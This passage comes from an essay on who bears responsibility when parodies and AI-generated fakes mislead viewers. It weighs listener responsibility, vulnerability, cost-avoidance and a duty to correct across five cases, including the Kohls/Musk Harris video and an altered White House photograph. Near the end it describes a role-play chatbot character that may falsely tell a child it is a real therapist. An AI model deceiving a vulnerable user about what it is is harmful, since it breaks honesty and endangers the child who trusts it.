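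Many people feel that Judith did something slightly less bad than lying. The philosopher Jonathan Adler described one reason, which others trace to Kant. A listener is "a rational, autonomous being" and is responsible for the inferences he draws, just as he is for his acts. The criminal law scholar Stuart Green called this principle *caveat auditor*, or "listener beware". Green, as quoted in Berman's *On the Moral Structure of White Collar Crime*, held that a listener is in some circumstances responsible, or partly responsible, for finding out whether a statement is true before believing it. He thought this helped to explain why American perjury law requires a literal falsehood. But he still considered misleading wrong, though less so than lying, and he pointed out in *Lying, Misleading, and Falsely Denying* (2001) that mail fraud and securities fraud require only deception.

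A parodist, who only pretends to assert things, seems to have a better defence than Judith. The case against the viewer then goes as follows:

1. Adults are rational and answer for the conclusions they draw.
2. A parodist doesn't assert the literal content of the parody.
3. A viewer who believes that content has supplied the assertion himself.
4. The mistake is therefore the viewer's responsibility.

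Leth (2022), in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, gives a reason not to hold listeners alone responsible for judging whether a speaker is serious. Speakers rarely say whether they are, so listeners have to infer it. No form of words could settle it, because a liar or a comedian could use the same words. If only listeners were responsible, anyone caught in a falsehood could claim to have been joking. Leth concludes that speakers must answer for whatever their listeners were *warranted* in assuming, so their responsibility depends on the intention they appeared to have. This is close to the reasonable-reader standard, now applied as a moral one.

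Other objections target the idea that a listener's extra effort or carelessness excuses the speaker. Berstler imagines a player who passes her partner two false messages, one in plain writing and one hidden in a word search. The partner works harder to read the second, but the sender is just as responsible for it. In *You shall not lie nor mislead (unless it is a need)*, Huete Rodríguez (2023) quotes Jennifer Saul's comparison of two mugging victims. One walks only through safe streets in daylight, and the other wanders through dangerous ones at night with money hanging out of his pocket. The second victim bears some responsibility for being mugged, but his mugger is no less culpable.

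These objections work against people who want their audience to form the false belief. Judith's brother understood what she meant and his only mistake was trusting her, whereas a viewer who thinks Harris recorded Kohls's video has misunderstood Kohls. *Caveat auditor* is therefore a better defense for a sincere parodist than for the deceivers philosophers devised it for, though it still fails him if viewers had good grounds for their mistake.

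It also assumes that checking is possible. Joseph Ellin, quoted in Lee's lecture handout *Why Lying is a Greater Wrong than Trickery*, blamed the deceived person partly because he "fails to ask the speaker to confirm the inference". Quentin could have asked Judith whether she liked the cake. Someone watching a reposted clip has nobody to ask and can only look for the original.

A second argument for making the audience responsible is that treating adults as unable to recognize a joke insults them. Lidsky's defence of the rational audience adds that treating them this way gives officials an excuse to decide what people may hear. These are good reasons not to remove satire but weaker reasons not to label it, because a label gives viewers more information and still lets them decide for themselves. Satirists also object that labels can spoil the joke.

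American fraud law shows the risk of demanding too much of listeners. Someone who sues for deceit must show that she justifiably relied on the falsehood. *A Wrong Turn* (Gergen, 2018) explains how courts turned this into a requirement of *reasonable* reliance. The stricter test was an unintended result of mid-twentieth-century efforts to make fraudsters liable to victims they could have predicted but had not specifically intended to cheat. Judges now use it to dismiss claims before hearing evidence, as they did with most of the suits against lower-tier law schools over misleading employment statistics. The test therefore protects some fraudsters from claims by people who trusted too easily.

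### What the maker controls

The maker of a generated clip knows that the event never happened, and at first may be the only person who does. The maker also chooses the cues that mark the clip as fiction, and can usually foresee that some viewers will miss them. Han would have a court weigh that foreseeable harm against the value of the speech. Camp, in *Just saying, just kidding*, reaches a similar standard from ordinary conversation. Joking gives a speaker considerable protection but not immunity. The test is how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to take the words, whatever the speaker later claims to have meant.

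The maker may also gain from realism, and it seems fair that whoever benefits from a risk should share the burden of any harm. But a comedian benefits when viewers recognize a good imitation, while a hoaxer benefits when they mistake it for the real thing. One way to distinguish them is to ask what the maker would have lost if nobody had been fooled. Kohls would probably have lost very little, since his joke worked for people who knew it was a joke.

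The philosopher Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* provides a different basis for the maker's duty. Goodin argued that we have responsibilities to family and friends for the same reason we have them to strangers, because other people are vulnerable to what we do. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a post on a teaching blog, quotes him as saying that people have special responsibilities to protect others "to the extent that those others are specially vulnerable" to their choices or dependent on them.

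Viewers and the person shown are both vulnerable to the maker of a realistic fake. Viewers can scroll past, search for the source or ask a friend. The person shown has far fewer ways to protect herself, because she can't add a cue to somebody else's video and may not learn of it until it has spread. Goodin's principle therefore supports a stronger duty to the person depicted than to the audience, and a stronger duty to a schoolgirl than to a vice president with a press office.

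Vulnerability alone can't determine who is responsible, since almost everyone online is a little vulnerable to everyone else. Formosa notes in *The role of vulnerability in Kantian ethics* that it may be unjust if a person is vulnerable to starvation because of how others distribute food, but not if he got lost in the desert through his own folly. A viewer who shares a headline after reading three words of it is closer to the second case. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, another post on the same blog, suggests a mixed account in which some special responsibilities also come from what people have voluntarily taken on. Newspapers and governments, unlike comedians, have undertaken to inform the public.

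Makers can also object that nobody foresees every audience. Real Life's *You Don't Say* argues that speech has more potential contexts than any speaker can calculate. Its example is Justine Sacco, a communications executive who in 2013 posted an ostensibly racist joke about AIDS in Africa, including the words "Just kidding", and then boarded a plane without wi-fi. By the time she landed she had thousands of angry replies, and she soon lost her job. The case is not quite parallel, because most of her critics were offended rather than deceived, but it shows how little an explicit cue does once a post spreads beyond its intended readers. A duty based on foresight can cover only the likely audience, which is small for someone with a few hundred followers and large for Kohls, whose living depends on videos that spread.

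### Whoever removes the cue

A person who drops the label makes a new version, and that version misleads people. If the missing title misled anyone who saw Musk's copy of the Harris video, Musk was responsible, and he could easily have avoided it by using X's repost function.

Sharers can reply that Kohls, the maker, could have put the mark inside the picture, where it would have been much harder to lose. That is true and may give him some of the responsibility, but as in the burglars' example, his omission doesn't make Musk's any smaller. A better reply is that many sharers never removed anything. Most of the more than 240,000 retweets of the video presumably came from people who had seen only the bare copy, and they can be blamed at most for not checking. If each of them had spent ten seconds looking for the original, it would have taken about 670 hours in all.

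Sometimes a platform removes the cue automatically, by stripping the metadata from an uploaded file or by showing only a headline and a photograph from a linked page. The platform's designers are responsible for the missing cue in much the same way as a careless sharer, but their choice affects every file that passes through the platform.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this, without first deciding who behaved badly, is to place the loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the expected loss.

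If a million people watch a generated clip and each spends ten seconds checking whether it is real, they spend about 2,800 hours in total. The maker could add a mark in a minute, which is less time than even seven viewers would spend checking.

The calculation leaves out the people who don't notice the mark. In the earlier illustration, a label informed about 19 percent of the audience, so it would save about 530 of the 2,800 hours, which still justifies a minute's work.

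Any harm the notice does to the joke is more serious, because it also falls on the audience. If each of a million viewers would have given up three seconds to see the joke unspoiled, the total loss is about 830 hours, which is more than the label saved. The loss would equal the saving at just under two seconds per viewer. Nobody has measured how a notice affects a parody, so Calabresi's method can't yet show whether parodists are the cheapest cost avoiders. The method gives a clearer answer for a realistic clip with no joke in it.

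Another problem is that some makers will ignore a rule requiring a notice. The consultant behind the fake Biden robocall would not have added one. Viewers therefore still have to check unmarked clips, and the rule mostly takes up the time of honest makers.

The best argument for putting duties on toolmakers and platforms is that they can act once for everyone, without the maker's help. TikTok already writes its AI label into downloaded files. Suppose another platform needed ten engineers for six months to do the same, or about 9,000 hours of work. At about ten seconds per view, viewers would spend that much time checking just over three clips with a million views each.

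But these companies know less than the maker does. A company's program can record that it generated a video, but the company can't know whether the user will present it as a joke, and anyone can run an open model that records nothing. When a company labels content for everyone, its mistakes also affect everyone. Lidsky's worry about officials deciding what the public can handle applies fairly well to a company deciding which jokes are clear enough.

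Companies may also lack a reason to act. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which creators choose whether to work without AI, use it and disclose it, or use it and hide it. Viewers value content less when it carries an AI label, and less still if the platform catches the creator hiding the use of AI. The platform detects hidden use imperfectly and can penalize the creators it catches.

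In Wu and colleagues' example, the platform detects 60 percent of hidden AI use, and content caught this way loses a further 20 percent of its labelled value. A parody might earn 100 without a label and 50 with one. If its maker hides the AI use, it earns 100 four times out of ten and 40 the other six, an average of 64. Hiding it is more profitable than disclosing it unless the penalty for being caught is more than about 23. They assume that detection is right more than half the time, but the audit of posts already in circulation found AI labels on only about a third of the deepfakes. At that rate, concealment earns 80 on average, and the penalty would have to exceed 90.

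In the full model, creators whose audiences most dislike AI tend to avoid it, those whose audiences don't mind it disclose it, and those in between hide it. Requiring disclosure always makes AI use more visible and lowers creators' total profit. The platform gains from the requirement only when AI content is moderately good and moderately cheap. Once AI is good enough to displace human work, the platform earns the most by setting no penalty, and under a disclosure rule, better detection would reduce its profit.

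Wu and colleagues model AI use and revenue, so their model treats a deceptive fake and an honest animation the same and leaves out harm to the person depicted. Still, their result fits Calabresi's reasoning. A platform can be the cheapest cost avoider and do nothing, because the harm from the mistakes falls on other people. In the United States, Section 230 largely shields platforms from liability for that harm.

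### The duty to correct

Most objections to labels concern their effect before or during the joke. A correction comes after viewers have had a chance to get the joke, and it can be aimed at those who didn't. It therefore avoids *The Onion*'s complaint that a notice at the top spoils the joke.

American law already contains a limited version of this duty. Under the Restatement, a person who says something false without expecting anyone to act on it, even as a joke, must speak up if he discovers that somebody is about to rely on it in a business deal with him. The rule covers only business deals, but the moral reasoning extends further. Once the speaker knows that a listener is about to act on a mistake he caused and could easily correct, he can no longer fairly leave her to draw her own conclusions.

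On this view, the duty to correct a mistake begins when someone knows that people have misunderstood, so a satirist doesn't have to monitor everyone who might misunderstand him. The duty also depends on reach, because the person best placed to correct a mistake is whoever can address the people who made it in the place where they made it. *Esquire*'s note met this standard because it appeared on the article itself, but Musk's pinned post didn't because it left his unlabelled copy unchanged. One adequate correction would have relieved everyone else of the duty.

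Critics of a satirist could abuse a duty to issue corrections by pretending to be confused, so he should have to respond only to signs of real confusion, such as readers demanding that an official lose her job. A false claim can keep influencing people even after it is corrected, which is a reason to issue corrections quickly.

Someone who won't correct an audience's mistake should at least let other people correct it. This duty is weaker than a duty to add a disclaimer, and harder to object to. Anthony Novak owed nobody a disclaimer on his fake police page, but he should have left up the comments that warned other visitors.

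### Five cases

The same questions apply to each case. Did viewers have good reason to make the mistake, and who controlled the cue they lacked? Who gained from the mistake, who was vulnerable, and who can reach the viewers who were mistaken?

| Case | Blame for the mistake | Legal liability | Duty to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled parody on its maker's own page | Careless viewers, or nobody | Unlikely for libel; a labelling duty in the EU if the maker is a professional | The maker, once he knows of real confusion |
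| Stripped repost | The person who dropped the label | Uncertain in the US; none under the EU's deepfake rule | The sharer, then the platform |
| Satire site with a notice only on its About page | The site, in part the platform | Depends on how absurd the article is | The site |
| Altered photograph on an official account | The officials | Very unlikely in the US | The same account |
| Role-play chatbot used by a child | The company | Possible, largely untested | The company, during the conversation |

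*Caveat auditor* works best for Kohls's labelled parody, because he gave viewers clear cues and gained little from anyone who missed them. A viewer whose phone cut off the title has a reasonable excuse, but that doesn't make Kohls to blame. According to his own lawyers, however, commenters had taken the video as factual, and he could have pinned a comment in a minute stating that Harris never recorded it.

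Musk reposted the video without its parody label, which shifts the blame to him, though for carelessness rather than deceit, given his laughing emoji. Because he also owned the platform, he had both the sharer's duty to correct the post and the platform's. Kohls could make later copies safer by putting a notice in the last few seconds of the video, after the joke. The notice would survive most copying, although viewers who left early would miss it.

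The satire site is harder to judge because it does carry a true notice. Suppose the site publishes deadpan stories about local officials, earns money from every click, and describes itself as satirical only on its About page. Leth recalls Pascal's attack on *mental restriction*, a doctrine under which a speaker could avoid lying by silently finishing a misleading sentence. A notice on a page that readers have no reason to open informs them about as little as that silent ending would, though it lets the site say that it told the truth.

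In an example from Berstler that also fits this case, Pam puts warning signs all over a dangerous building site, and Gertrude ignores them and breaks her leg. The signs ordinarily clear Pam of blame, but not if she knows that Gertrude is contrary and put them up to lure her in. According to Webber's (2023) summary, Clea Rees argues that misleading is generally worse than lying because it exploits a listener's trust in what a speaker implies as well as in what he asserts.

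Asking the owner to move the notice to the end of every article could show which kind of site this is. Readers would have finished the joke by then, so the notice would change the response only of those who had believed the story. If the owner refuses because fewer people would share the articles, he is earning money from those readers' mistake. A court might still protect him, since the Supreme Court of Texas treated a disclaimer as only one signal among many. The platform shares some of the blame if its link previews show only a headline and a picture. Facebook tested a "[Satire]" tag on links to *The Onion* in 2014, so a remedy that works for every reader at once is at least possible.

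In the fourth case, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, on 22 January 2026 over a protest that had interrupted a church service in St. Paul, Minnesota. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph in which Armstrong looked composed. Soon afterwards, the White House's X account posted what appeared to be the same photograph, except that Armstrong was sobbing. When the *Guardian* asked whether someone had altered it, the White House pointed to a post by one of its communications officials, Kaelan Dorr, who had written, "The memes will continue."

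Dorr's remark implies that people should have recognized the picture as a joke. But the image had no comic exaggeration, and viewers had good reason to take an arrest photograph from a government account as a record. Under Camp's standard, calling it a joke later doesn't change what a reasonable official would have expected people to see. Saul observes that people sometimes choose to mislead so that they can deny it afterwards, which does them no credit. Goodin's principle applies especially strongly because Armstrong was in the custody of the government that posted the picture. Lidsky's presumption that citizens can judge for themselves is meant to protect them from the state, so officials can hardly use it to excuse the state's own fake.

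The officials are more clearly to blame than anyone in the other cases, but they are among the least likely to pay damages. Federal law bars libel claims against the United States and generally protects federal employees from personal liability for what they do in their jobs. About all that remains is the duty to correct, which they can meet with a single post.

In the last case, a child talks for months with a chatbot character. The argument for audience responsibility assumes a rational, autonomous adult, so it doesn't apply. The company is maker, toolmaker and platform at once, so it can shift responsibility to few others besides the parents. As quoted in *Parental Responsibility*, Goodin accepted that society decides who looks after the young, typically their parents, but held that the responsibilities "flow fundamentally from the child's special vulnerabilities". A company whose product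 becomes a child's daily confidant has made the child vulnerable to it as well. Parents have duties too, but they can't read every message.

Ellin's advice to ask the speaker for confirmation fails here, because a character that stays in role may say yes when a child asks whether it is a real therapist. The child must then choose between that answer and a line under the chat box stating that everything is made up. The company could program the character to drop its role whenever a user sincerely asks whether it is human. It could also keep children out. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, more than a year after Megan Garcia sued over her son's death.
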